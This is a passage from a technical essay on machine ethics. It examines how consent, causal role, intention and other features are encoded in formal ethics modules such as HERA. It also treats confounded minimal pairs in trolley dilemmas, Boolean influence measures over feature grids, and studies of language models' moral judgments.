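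Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to a system designed by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that scores respect for autonomy alongside benefit and harm. They imagine a company that gives false evidence against a manager, sending her to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand shareholders gain one point each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 for the system to forbid this. With only one shareholder, −2 is enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

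The third encoding avoids this problem by using the act label. Hitting someone with a trolley is labelled −1 without their consent and 0 with it. Deontology and double effect forbid the throw without consent and permit it with consent, however many people are on the main track. Consent does not change the other modules' verdicts.

The choice of encoding determines whether the person in the original switch case has consented. The baseline model describes someone who has not agreed if consent changes the value of the death, but someone who has agreed if consent removes a negative label from the act. Lindner and colleagues do not say whether the person on their sidetrack has been asked.

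Encoding consent in the act label is probably closest to how people usually think about it, since permission can turn an assault into surgery without changing the cut. But the module cannot derive this effect, so the modeller has to enter it. Treating the death as worth zero is the hardest encoding to defend, because a volunteer who dies has still lost a life. Representing consent as a separate consequence still counts the death but requires an arbitrary number, so a blank row for consent might mean only that the modeller chose a small number.

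### A principle with a place for consent

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a system in which consent has a more definite role. They describe a decision as an action plan, which states the reasons an agent takes to justify an action. The plan C(a) ⇒ A(a) means that agent a will do A when the reasons C apply. A plan is ethical only if everyone with the same reasons can act on it, it produces at least as much benefit as any other ethical option, and it respects other people's autonomy.

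In words, their autonomy principle says that nobody should adopt a plan that he must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. They write the principles in quantified modal logic, which adds operators for ideas such as possibility to ordinary logic and can make statements about all agents. Agent a's plan is consistent with the plan C′(b) ⇒ A′(b) of another agent b when this holds:

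◇ₐ P(A(a) and A′(b)) or not □ₐ P(C(a) and C′(b))

P means that the statement that follows is physically possible. ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe the statement, and □ₐ means that rationality requires a to believe it. The plans are consistent if a can rationally believe that the two actions could happen together, or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

The second half of the formula explains why some coercion is acceptable. Kim and colleagues describe a woman who plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. She hasn't noticed an approaching car, and a man pulls her back. She cannot both cross and be held back, so the actions conflict. But her reason for crossing applies only when no cars are coming, and his reason for stopping her applies only when one is. The two reasons can never apply together, so he has not violated her autonomy.

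Consent likewise changes the plan of the person who gives it, as the formula has no term for consent itself. Hooker and Kim explain that if b has agreed to be blocked from doing A under a condition C, every rational plan of b's that leads to A must include "not C" among its reasons. Someone who blocks b when C holds then acts on reasons that contradict b's reasons, so the plans do not conflict.

The main example is a machine that reminds a patient to take medicine and can notify a supervisor if the patient refuses. In the version analysed most closely, the patient loses some privileges if the machine notifies the supervisor. A policy of notifying only with the patient's informed consent respects autonomy, because any plan she has to use those privileges after refusing the medicine must apply only if she has not consented. A policy of notifying without consent conflicts with such a plan, and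 is unethical if any patient has one.

They also argue that notification alone would not violate the patient's autonomy, even if she disliked it, because a preference is not an action plan. But the Andersons scored notification as a violation. The two systems would therefore differ on whether autonomy was at stake, even if they reached the same verdict.

Neither paper applies the principle to the trolley problem, but the formula can be applied to it. Suppose the person on the sidetrack plans to go home because her family is expecting her. She cannot go home if the trolley kills her, and her reason for going home and the bystander's reason for throwing the switch can both hold at once, so throwing it violates her autonomy. If she has agreed to be hit to save the five, her plan must be to go home if her family is expecting her and no trolley has to be diverted onto her track. The bystander's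 reason for throwing the switch is that a trolley does have to be diverted, so the two plans no longer conflict and the principle permits throwing it.

The formula does not distinguish between actions and omissions, so it also applies to refraining. Kim and colleagues conclude, for example, that a driver who sees a pedestrian dash in front of his car and fails to brake would violate the pedestrian's autonomy. The five people on the main track presumably have plans too, so under the formula refraining is a violation whether or not the one person consents. If that person does not consent, the bystander has no permissible option. Hooker and Kim use a version in which one action must "interfere" with another, but they do not define interference, so a modeller could decide that a bystander who does nothing interferes with nobody.

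Consent also affects the test of benefit, which compares a plan only with alternatives that pass the other two tests. Without consent, throwing the switch violates autonomy and is not eligible, so refraining passes the test of benefit. With consent, throwing the switch becomes eligible if everyone could act on the same plan, and refraining then fails because throwing the switch saves more people. Under the three encodings, HERA's utilitarian module changed its verdict only when the overridden will had a value of −8 or worse.

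This system is better suited to consent than HERA because it has a rule for the effect of consent and does not need to assign consent a number. The modeller must still decide whether consent is present. Hooker and Kim require the person to understand what she is agreeing to and to have realistic alternatives, but the formula does not test for either. Someone with a few seconds to answer a stranger at a railway switch may meet neither requirement.

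### The first feature map

The table covers HERA's five modules and lists only the verdicts that change. The first five rows compare each edited case with the baseline. The consent rows compare the case without consent to the one with it, assigning −1 to the overridden will. A dash means the module's verdict does not change.

| Feature changed | Utilitarian | Pareto | Deontological | Do-no-harm | Double effect |
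|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role: the death stops the trolley | – | – | – | – | throw becomes forbidden (bad means) |
| Intention: the bystander also wants the death | – | – | – | – | throw becomes forbidden (bad aim) |
| Numbers: one life against one | refrain becomes permissible | – | – | – | throw becomes forbidden (total is 0) |
| Act label: the throw is bad in itself | – | – | throw becomes forbidden | – | throw becomes forbidden (bad action) |
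| Backup cause: the one person would die anyway | – | refrain becomes forbidden | – | throw becomes permissible | – |
| Consent: the death is worth 0 | – | – | – | throw becomes permissible | – |
| Consent: the death and survival are both worth 0 | – | refrain becomes forbidden | – | throw becomes permissible | – |
| Consent: no will is overridden | – | – | – | – | – |
| Consent: the negative act label is lifted | – | – | throw becomes permissible | – | throw becomes permissible |

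## Producing variants and checking that only one feature has changed

Each edit to the switch case changed only one part of the case model. This is the most controlled way to produce a variant, but it holds fixed only the entries the modeller writes. The program derives other facts from those entries, such as who dies and what causes what, and one edit can change several of them. For example, the new equation for the person who would die anyway also changed how many people die if the agent refrains and what throwing the switch causes. It is therefore worth comparing the derived facts of two cases as well as their entries.

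A second method is to write a template with gaps and fill them with every combination of a few features. Three features with two values each give eight cases, and each feature has four minimal pairs, one for each setting of the other two. The wording outside the gaps stays the same, but the phrases that fill them may differ in more than the intended feature.

Prose versions give the writer more freedom but make it harder to change only one feature. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 moral minimal pairs, which differ in a word, a token (a unit of text that a language model processes), a phrase or the context. One pair contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save "your public face". Only the purpose of the lie changes, but the new purpose is both selfish and less important, so the pair can't show which difference matters. Text length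 is also hard to hold fixed. Only 64% of the moral pairs have the same number of tokens in both versions.

In a simulation, the experimenter changes one setting and reruns the same agents on the same maps. The result is usually a rate over many runs, so two conditions can differ by chance even when the setting has no effect.

### Two trolley cases that differ twice

In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2016) formalized three theories and worked out each theory's verdict on the switch case (their "crazy trolley") and the footbridge case (their "fatman"). A decision can be acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

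Their consequentialist module prefers one decision to another if both its good results and its bad results are preferable. If only one of these comparisons favours it, the verdict is undetermined. The deontological module looks up whether the modeller has labelled the decision good, neutral or bad, and rejects it only if it is bad. The double effect module applies three rules:

1. The decision must be good or neutral.
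2. No bad result may be an end or a means to a good one. They call this the collateral damage rule.
3. The bad results must be proportionate to the good ones.

They reported these verdicts:

| Case and decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy trolley: move the switch | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Crazy trolley: do nothing | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
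| Fatman: push him | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Fatman: do nothing | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |

Unlike HERA, this double effect module counts the five deaths as a result of doing nothing. It rejects doing nothing because five deaths are not proportionate to saving one life, so it rejects both options in the footbridge case.

Bonnemains and colleagues write that the footbridge case shows the usefulness of the collateral damage rule, but their switch and footbridge cases differ in two recorded features. They label moving the switch neutral and pushing the man bad, and the death is a side effect in the switch case but a means in the footbridge case. Two features with two values each make four cases, and they gave verdicts on two. The other two verdicts below are calculated from their definitions, assuming that one death remains proportionate to saving five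 lives.

| Label of the action | Role of the death | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Side effect | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | published (crazy trolley) |
| Neutral | Means | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable (rule 2) | calculated |
| Bad | Side effect | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable (rule 1) | calculated |
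| Bad | Means | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable (rules 1 and 2) | published (fatman) |

The second row could describe the curved track, if the modeller still regards moving the switch as neutral. The third row could describe the ordinary switch case, if the modeller thinks that diverting a trolley onto a person is killing him.

The deontological verdict depends only on the label and not on the role of the death, so the published pair gives no evidence that this module is sensitive to using someone as a means. Double effect rejects the push both because of its label and because it breaks the collateral damage rule, and either reason is sufficient. If a programmer deleted that rule, the module would still reject the push. Only the second row, which Bonnemains and colleagues did not include, shows the rule's effect.

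The paper does not explain how to choose a label, which it describes as complex and dependent on context. The choice affects which variants the grid can include. If a modeller calls the push bad because it involves physical violence, the label and the causal role are separate features. But if the modeller calls it bad because it uses a man's death to save others, the label already includes the causal role. Changing the role while keeping the label would then make no sense, and the double effect module would count the same objection twice.

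*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018), a later paper, lists the verdict of each rule separately, which makes the double violation easier to see. The push breaks the first two rules and respects the third. The paper also says that the model does not yet include intention and assumes that the agent never wants anything bad to happen. Intention is therefore constant across the cases, but only because the model has no way to vary it.

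Bonnemains and colleagues (2018) also show that a verdict can change even when the case stays the same. A military drone can block a missile that threatens civilians, which would destroy the drone, or carry on and destroy the enemy launcher, which would protect a strategic factory. Whether the second choice is acceptable under the doctrine of double effect depends on how the module compares the set of bad results with the set of good ones. One method requires every bad result to be proportionate to some good one. The choice passes this test because Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harming the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory. The other method requires every good result to have some bad result proportionate to it. The choice fails this test because harming civilians is not proportionate to keeping the drone undamaged. Someone who changes the comparison method between two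 cases could therefore wrongly conclude that a change in the story flipped the verdict.

### Three HERA dilemmas and a closer pair

The three dilemmas that Lindner and colleagues used to test HERA differ even more. The table shows the case model for each dilemma, with words in place of the variables.

| Entry | Switch | Boat | Lie to Mr. Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | Throwing kills one; not throwing kills five | Not throwing the man sinks the boat; the throw or the sinking kills him; the sinking kills three others | The lie causes a false belief, which causes motivation, then exercise, then health |
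| Bad results | one death: −1; five deaths: −5 | one death: −1; three deaths: −3 | false belief: −1; poor health: −5 |
| Good results | one survives: +1; five survive: +5 | one survives: +1; three survive: +3 | good health: +5 |
| Goal of acting | the five survive | the three survive | good health |

Every row differs, but the curved track is an intermediate case between the switch and the lie. On that track, throwing the switch causes a death worth −1, and the death causes a rescue worth +5. The lie causes a false belief worth −1, which leads to health worth +5. The lie also has two extra steps with no value. Its model assigns no value to avoiding the false belief, whereas the trolley model assigns +1 to the one person's survival.

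Deception does not affect the verdicts, and neither does the fact that Mr. Smith is both the person misled and the person helped, because the models have no entries for these features. By HERA's definitions, each of the five modules gives the same verdict on killing someone to stop the trolley as on misleading Mr. Smith for his health. (This is a calculation; Lindner and colleagues do not report it.) One can therefore go from the switch case to the lie in small steps, and the double effect verdict changes only at the step that turns the bad result into a means.

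Some pairs are confounded: they are presented as differing in one feature but differ in several. Small steps are a good way to repair such a pair, but they explain only the module's verdict. If someone thinks the lie is wrong because it is disrespectful to Mr. Smith, none of these steps tests that reason.

### Can a death be a means without being intended?

HERA checks intention and means in separate conditions, so a modeller can change either one alone. It is less clear that the two can vary separately in an agent. If a bystander knows that the trolley will stop only by hitting the person on the track, and diverts it for that reason, many people would say that he intends to hit that person.

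HERA uses "intends" narrowly. Lindner and colleagues list Mr. Smith's health as the only consequence the robot intends by lying, even though its plan requires him to believe something false. Their list of intentions therefore covers the agent's goals, and a separate condition covers the means.

A death can also help cause a rescue without the agent planning it. Suppose the bystander believes that the sidetrack leads safely away, but it curves back and the person's body stops the trolley. The death is then a but-for cause of the rescue, so HERA's double effect module forbids throwing the switch. A defender of the principle would probably disagree, because the bystander did not use the death for anything. The program treats this bystander the same as one who relies on the collision, because the case model records how the world works but has no separate entry for what the agent believes.

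Even the bystander who knows about the curve can deny that he intends the death. He might say that he only needs the body to block the trolley and would be delighted if the person survived. If this defence works, it also excuses the man who pushes someone off a footbridge. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. The principle of double effect forbids harm as a means, but an agent can often describe the means so narrowly that the harm is not part of it. A standard example is a bomber who attacks civilians to demoralise the enemy, and says he needs them only to appear dead until the war is over.

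The problem affects HERA directly. Suppose the modeller of the curved track adds a consequence h, meaning that the trolley hits the person, with a value of 0. The equations become:

- h := a1 (throwing the switch makes the trolley hit the person)
- c1 := h (being hit kills the person)
- c2 := not h (the five die unless the trolley hits the person)

The same people live and die as before. But if the program now forces c1 to be false, the trolley still hits the person and the five are still safe. The death is no longer a but-for cause of the rescue, so double effect permits a throw that it forbade when the model had no separate entry for the collision. This follows from HERA's definitions, so the change in verdict between the straight and curved tracks can disappear because a modeller described the same events in more detail.

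Bonnemains and colleagues' rule has the same weakness. They say that double effect forbids the drone's self-sacrifice because its destruction saves the civilians. More accurately, blocking the missile saves the civilians and also destroys the drone. If the modeller records the blocking separately, the destruction becomes a side effect and the module accepts the sacrifice, which Bonnemains and colleagues had already found to satisfy the other two rules.

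One reply is to accept the narrow description. The principle is then easy to apply, but it permits the bomber's attack if he needs only the appearance of death, and few of the principle's defenders would want that.

Another reply is that a harm counts as intended if it is close enough to what the agent intends, but it is hard to say how close. If the harm must follow logically, the rule is too narrow, because a person could survive being hit by a trolley. A rule that counts any practically certain harm is too broad. It would also forbid the baseline throw, because the person on the ordinary sidetrack is just as certain to die once the bystander diverts the trolley.

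A modeller could instead count the intended event as a harm in itself. Being hit by a trolley is bad even for someone who survives, so h might have a value of −1. The collision is then a bad means, so double effect again forbids the throw on the curved track. It still permits the throw on the straight track, where the collision does nothing to save the five, so the verdict flips between the tracks as it did originally. But this does not help with the bomber, because merely appearing dead may not be a harm.

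Some philosophers revise the principle to concern involving people rather than intending harm. On this view, it is wrong to make someone part of a plan, without their agreement, in a way the agent knows will harm them, whether or not the harm itself is useful. This distinguishes the push from the switch without an exact rule about closeness, although critics can object that it replaces double effect with a principle against using people. Lindner and Bentzen's narrow definition of treating someone as a means works similarly. It still forbids the throw after the modeller separates the collision from the death, provided the model records the collision as affecting the person.

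No method of producing variants can settle this dispute, but a feature map can specify which description it uses. An entry labelled "means" should specify which event is the means and whether the model gives that event a negative value.

### Filling a template with moral dilemmas

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used a template to generate cases that varied three features: whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable or would happen anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details, producing 50 scenarios with eight versions each.

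In one scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park, but the work will temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In the avoidable version, the park would stay open if she did nothing, while in the unavoidable version it would close anyway "because of a city mandate for construction". Only that sentence changes, but the mandate also adds the city's authority, which might make the closure seem more legitimate.

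The pairs for action and omission change more than one feature. In the omission version, Noor's colleague renovates the park and Noor does not stop her. This adds a second agent who is responsible for the harm, and Noor would have to interfere with a colleague to prevent it. Fränken and colleagues suggest this might explain why their results differ from those of studies in which someone merely lets events take their course.

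The pairs that contrast harm as a means with harm as a side effect are the least controlled. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish the two when it wrote both in one response, so the researchers generated them separately, which meant that the harms and benefits could also differ. To check, they asked 80 people to rate how good or bad the outcomes were in ten scenarios, and found no credible difference between the two causal structures. This makes an overall imbalance less likely, but individual pairs could still differ.

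Noor's story also has a form of the closeness problem. The residents' disappointment is arguably a side effect of closing the park, even in the version labelled "means", where the text presents their loss as a means of improving it. The work requires the closure, but the facilities would improve just as much if the residents did not mind it.

In the main experiment, 100 people each judged 16 items, all with mild harms and benefits. They rated whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The table gives the estimated differences, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

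| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People found harm less permissible when it was a means or when it was avoidable, and they were more likely to think that the agent intended it. The stories changed the causal structure without saying what the agent wanted, and readers inferred a difference in intention. A writer who wants to change the causal role without also changing the perceived intention would have to state the intention in both versions, and readers might still not believe it.

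Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of action versus omission, but their interval for permissibility excludes zero. People judged causing the harm slightly more permissible than failing to prevent it, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Because the omission stories added another agent, this small difference is little evidence about omissions in general. The researchers describe their effects as rather weak and suggest that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not.

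GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are models from 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Both generally judged harm less permissible when it was a means to an end or avoidable, and neither clearly distinguished actions from omissions. Their ratings correlated with people's, but when asked about intention they often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating. GPT-4 had also written the stories it was judging.

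### Asking a language model to apply a theory

Researchers can prompt a language model to judge a case as a utilitarian or a Kantian would. This is much easier than writing a theory module, but the prompt contains no formula that a reader can check, and any word in the case may affect the model's verdict.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, told 14 models that they were ethics experts guided by one of ten philosophies, including utilitarianism, deontology and loyalty to family. Each model answered 27 trolley problems under each philosophy, which gave 3,780 decisions. This design changes the theory and keeps the case the same, the reverse of a minimal pair. The problems come from an existing collection and were not built as controlled pairs, but the first two happen to form one. In both, a trolley is heading for five people, but pulling the lever kills one person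 in the first and four in the second. Comparing the answers to these two problems under each philosophy would give one row of a feature map.

Other recent work also varies something other than a moral feature of the case. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gives 13 models a named framework and existing sets of moral questions in six languages. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) pairs each of 156 dilemmas with five theories to make 780 training prompts, keeping each story's premises the same. To check each candidate dilemma, a program writes the situation and two competing duties as logical constraints, and a solver tests whether the agent can fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 29 failed. A similar check could confirm that a case is still a dilemma after an edit.

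In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) kept the theory and the underlying situation fixed and changed how they asked the question. They gave three fairly small models three versions of each question, translated the answers into logic, and looked for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% for some combinations of theory and scenario. Some of these contradictions may be reasonable responses to the slightly different moral tensions in the three versions. But if a model often contradicts itself when the situation is the same, a single change of verdict between two situations is weak evidence that the changed feature mattered.

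Small changes in wording can make a model seem to follow a different ethical theory. Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models on more than one wording of the switch case in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* GPT-4o had seemed less utilitarian than the others because it often refused to answer when the user asked "Should I...?" When asked questions such as "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models converged on utilitarian answers.

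Adding a sentence to a dilemma can also change a model's verdict regardless of what the sentence says. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that irrelevant negative text generally made models more disapproving of other people's behaviour. For one small model, Gemma-3-4B, the share of verdicts condemning everyone involved rose by 7.10% compared with no added text, but by only 4.45% compared with neutral added text, so some of the change came from adding any text at all. If two versions of a dilemma differ by an added sentence about consent, the test therefore needs a control version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. It also needs several rewordings of each case to show whether verdicts differ more between cases than between wordings of the same case.

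### Changing one setting in a simulation

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested their five simulated rescue vehicles on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims and five hazard zones. Moving into a hazardous square took six units of time in one condition and one unit, like any other move, in the other. Entering a hazard broke a norm in both conditions, and the researchers say that the conditions differed only in how long entering one took.

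With the time cost, the deontic vehicle, which avoids hazards, completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues, while the amoral vehicle, which simply follows orders, completed 72.6%. Without the time cost, the deontic vehicle completed 81.1% and the amoral vehicle completed all of them. Obeying the norm therefore improved performance only because of the slow ground, as the researchers conclude.

But the deontic vehicle's result should not have changed. It never entered a hazard, so it never incurred the time penalty, yet its success rate fell by 0.2 percentage points, or two maps in 1,000. Something else may have changed as well. The researchers say that all five vehicles used the same maps within each condition, but the maps may have differed between conditions. The route planner might also have taken the time penalty into account or made some choices at random. The difference is far too small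 to affect the main result, but it shows why it is useful to include an agent that the changed setting should not affect.

The setting affects the utilitarian vehicle in two ways. Hazards slow it down, and because its utility formula subtracts elapsed time, the delay can change which victims it decides to help. The experiment changes only one setting, but the change in the vehicle's success rate reflects both longer travel times and different decisions.

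Comparisons between vehicles are harder to interpret because their programs can differ in more than one rule. The "utilitarian-deontic" vehicle avoids hazards and may turn aside for extra victims. The "dutiful" vehicle does the same, but first checks that it can still reach its assigned victim in time. Without the time penalty, the dutiful vehicle completed 81.1% of assigned rescues, compared with 50.7% for the other. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues attribute this difference to keeping commitments. However, the dutiful vehicle is also limited to one extra rescue per mission, while the other has no such limit, and making fewer detours could by itself help it arrive on time.

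The commitment check probably explains most of the difference, because it rules out exactly the detours that would make the vehicle late. To measure the check's effect, the researchers would need a sixth vehicle with the limit on extra rescues but no commitment check.

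## From single flips to a map of features

Every comparison in the first feature map starts from the same case, in which nothing else counts against throwing the switch. A feature may have a different effect if the bystander also has a grudge, or if only one life is at stake. A modeller can check this by building every combination of a few features and running the module on all of them.

### A module as a function of features

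Suppose a modeller chooses k features and records each as 0 if it is absent and 1 if it is present. This gives 2ᵏ possible cases, and the module is a function f that assigns a verdict to each. The module flips on feature i at a case x if f(x) ≠ f(xⁱ), where xⁱ is the case that differs from x only in that feature. The influence of the feature is the share of all cases at which this happens:

influence of i = (number of cases x with f(x) ≠ f(xⁱ)) ÷ 2ᵏ

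Harder, Jantsch and colleagues (2023), in *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions*, trace this measure to work from 1985 and note that it also measures power in voting schemes. *On the sum of L1 influences* (2013) gives a geometric version. Each case is a corner of a cube, and each edge joins two cases that differ in one feature, so each edge is a minimal pair. A feature's influence is the share of edges in its direction along which the verdict changes.

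Four of the earlier edits to the switch case can serve as an example for the double effect module:

- **Means:** the track curves, and the one person's death stops the trolley.
- **Intended harm:** the bystander also wants that person dead.
- **Poor balance:** only one person stands on the main track.
- **Bad act label:** the throw has a label of −1.

Each edit changes a different entry in the case model, so a modeller can combine them freely. The bystander always intends to save whoever is on the main track, which meets the principle's requirement of a good aim.

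The module permits throwing the switch only if all four features are absent, which is 1 case in 16. Adding any one feature to that case flips the verdict. The means feature changes the verdict only when the other three are absent. They are absent in two cases, the ordinary switch case and the plain curved track, so its influence is 2/16, or 1/8. The same reasoning gives 1/8 for each of the other features. These figures, like the others below for HERA's modules, are calculated from the published definitions and do not appear in the HERA papers.

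| Features present | Number of cases | Verdict on the throw | Single changes that flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | permissible | adding any of the four |
| One | 4 | forbidden | removing that feature |
| Two or more | 11 | forbidden | none |

### What changing one feature at a time misses

A modeller who starts from the ordinary switch case and changes one feature at a time looks at five of the 16 cases and finds that every feature is decisive. Another might start from a case like Bonnemains and colleagues' footbridge, which has both a bad label and a death that serves as a means. None of the four single changes would flip the verdict there, so this modeller would fill the double effect column with dashes and might conclude that the principle ignores all four features.

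The earlier feature map also makes the deontology and double effect modules look alike, because its row for the act label shows the throw becoming forbidden under both. Over the 16 cases, however, changing the label always changes the deontological verdict, so the label has an influence of 1. Its influence on the double effect verdict is 1/8, because the throw is usually forbidden for some other reason too.

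Single changes can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose that throwing the switch overrides the will of the person on the sidetrack, and the modeller gives this a value of −1. In a second edit, two people stand on the main track instead of five. The double effect module adds up the direct consequences of the throw as follows:

| People on the main track | No will overridden | Will overridden |
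|---|---|---|
| Five | 4: permissible | 3: permissible |
| Two | 1: permissible | 0: forbidden |

Neither edit alone changes the top-left verdict, but the two together do. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised the same possibility as an objection to arguments from paired cases.

Influence measures how often changing a feature changes the verdict, regardless of how much it changes the total. Both features in this small table have an influence of 1/2, even though removing three people lowers the total by 3 and overriding someone's will lowers it by only 1.

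Harder and colleagues prove that a feature's influence is always the average of its influence in two halves of the grid, one where some other feature is absent and one where that feature is present. This property helps to locate interactions. In the four-feature example, the means feature has an influence of 1/4 when the act label is neutral and 0 when the label is bad. Its overall influence is therefore 1/8, and the difference between the halves shows that the two features interact.

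They also use the derivative of a function, a formula that is true in exactly the cases where changing a given feature changes the result. For the means feature, the derivative is "no intended harm, no poor balance and no bad label". A feature map would be more useful if it printed this condition instead of the number 1/8, because a reader can use the condition to predict what will happen in a new case.

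Changing several features together requires choosing how to define their joint influence. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) lists four definitions. A simple measure is how often some change to the group would alter the verdict, given the values of the remaining features. For any two of the four features here, this is possible only when the other two are absent, which is one setting in four.

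### How the choice of cases changes the numbers

A feature's influence depends on which other features the modeller includes in the grid. If the modeller adds a fifth feature, the lack of any good intention, the module permits 1 case in 32 and every feature's influence falls to 1/16, even though the principle has not changed.

Describing one feature in more detail can have the opposite effect. Suppose the modeller replaces "poor balance" with the two features from the small table, so that the balance is poor only when two people are on the main track and the throw overrides someone's will. Poor balance now occurs in a quarter of the cases instead of half, so the means feature is decisive more often. Its influence rises from 1/8 to 3/16, even though the modeller hasn't changed the means feature or the condition that uses it.

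The calculation also assumes that all the cases count equally. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, defines influence relative to a probability distribution over cases. If each of the four features is present with probability p, independently of the others, each has an influence of (1 − p)³ on the double effect verdict. This is about 0.73 if the features are rare (p = 0.1), 0.125 if p = 0.5, and 0.001 if they are common (p = 0.9). The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among a group, is the influence under another distribution, and it gives each of the four features 1/4.

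The principle of double effect doesn't specify how often bystanders have grudges, so there is no correct distribution to use. A designer who knows what situations a robot will meet could choose a distribution for practical purposes. The results would then describe the module's behaviour in that robot's surroundings, and could be quite different for another robot with the same module.

### What a full grid costs

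With k yes-or-no features, changing one feature at a time from a base case requires k + 1 cases. The full grid has 2ᵏ cases and k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ minimal pairs. Four features give 16 cases and 32 pairs, which a patient person can check by hand. Ten give 1,024 cases and 5,120 pairs, and twenty give more than a million cases. If the cases are stories for people to judge, even ten features are far too many.

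The harder problem for a program is checking that every combination makes sense. The curved track has the equation c2 := not c1, so the five die exactly when the one person lives. The derailment edit, where the one person would die anyway, has the equation c1 := a1 or c2. If a modeller combines the two and the bystander refrains, the second equation means that the one person dies exactly when the five die. This contradicts the first equation, so no outcome satisfies both.

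The more accurate equation for the curved track, c2 := not (a1 and c1), removes the contradiction. But it still makes each death depend on the other in some circumstances, which Lindner and colleagues do not allow. Lindner and Möllney require only that the dependence not be circular within a single option, and the combined model meets that requirement. So this cell of the grid exists under one paper's rules but not the other's, though both papers come from the same project.

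Influence can sometimes be calculated without listing every case. In general the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Even so, for a benchmark circuit with 1,072 variables, whose full list would have had 2¹⁰⁷² rows, Harder and colleagues computed influence in 0.23 seconds by one method and about 8.6 seconds by another. A modeller who has the module's formula can therefore avoid much of the work of running the grid. This isn't possible for someone who can only observe verdicts, as with a prompted language model.

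### Reading the reasons off the formula

Lindner and Möllney also work from the formula, but they look for the reasons behind a single verdict instead of an average over many cases. Their program distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons. Möllney's German bachelor's thesis on the same program, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (2019), illustrates the difference with a forest fire. If the fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, each is necessary but not sufficient, whereas if either could start the fire alone, each is sufficient but not necessary.

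A sufficient reason for a verdict is a set of true facts that guarantees the verdict and contains nothing superfluous. Logicians call this a prime implicant of the formula. A necessary reason is a statement that must be true for the verdict to hold, again with nothing superfluous. Logicians call this a prime implicate, and it can consist of alternatives joined by "or".

Their main example is a trolley case with one person on each track. If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2, on the sidetrack, survives. The do-no-harm module permits refraining as long as neither of these outcomes is both bad and caused by refraining. Four combinations of facts would guarantee this:

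| Person 1's death | Person 2's survival | True in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| not caused by refraining | not caused by refraining | yes |
| not caused by refraining | not bad | yes |
| not bad | not caused by refraining | no |
| not bad | not bad | no |

Lindner and Möllney print the wrong outcomes for the last two combinations, but Möllney gives the right pattern for the five-person case. The first two rows are the sufficient reasons the program can cite, because the model treats death as bad.

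There are two necessary reasons. The first is that either refraining does not cause person 1's death or that death is not bad. The second is the same condition applied to person 2's survival. Since person 1's death is bad in the model, the program shortens the first reason to "refraining does not cause person 1's death". This fact is also part of both sufficient reasons, which makes it a necessary part of a sufficient reason. The program can therefore output the explanation that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

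Lindner and Möllney take the idea of such a part from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that what we call a cause is usually an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. They drop the requirement that the part be insufficient. Otherwise the deontological module's verdict could never have a reason of this kind, because it depends on a single fact, the act label, which is both necessary and sufficient.

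Necessary and sufficient reasons both help to fill in a feature map. If a necessary reason is a single fact, making it false will flip the verdict. While the facts in a sufficient reason remain true, no other change can flip it. In the example with four features, the permissible verdict on the ordinary switch case has one sufficient reason, the absence of all four. Each absence is also a necessary reason, so adding any one of the features flips the verdict.

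A predicted flip may still be impossible to produce. According to the program's explanation, refraining would be forbidden if it caused person 1's death. But under HERA's convention refraining never causes anything, so no case model that follows the convention can produce this flip. The explanation describes the formula correctly, but someone who asks what would have to change in the situation gets an answer that HERA cannot represent.

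### When either of two reasons is enough

Lindner and Möllney also describe a case in which pulling the lever causes two deaths. The do-no-harm module forbids it, and the program finds two sufficient reasons:

- person 1's death is bad, and pulling the lever causes it
- person 2's death is bad, and pulling the lever causes it

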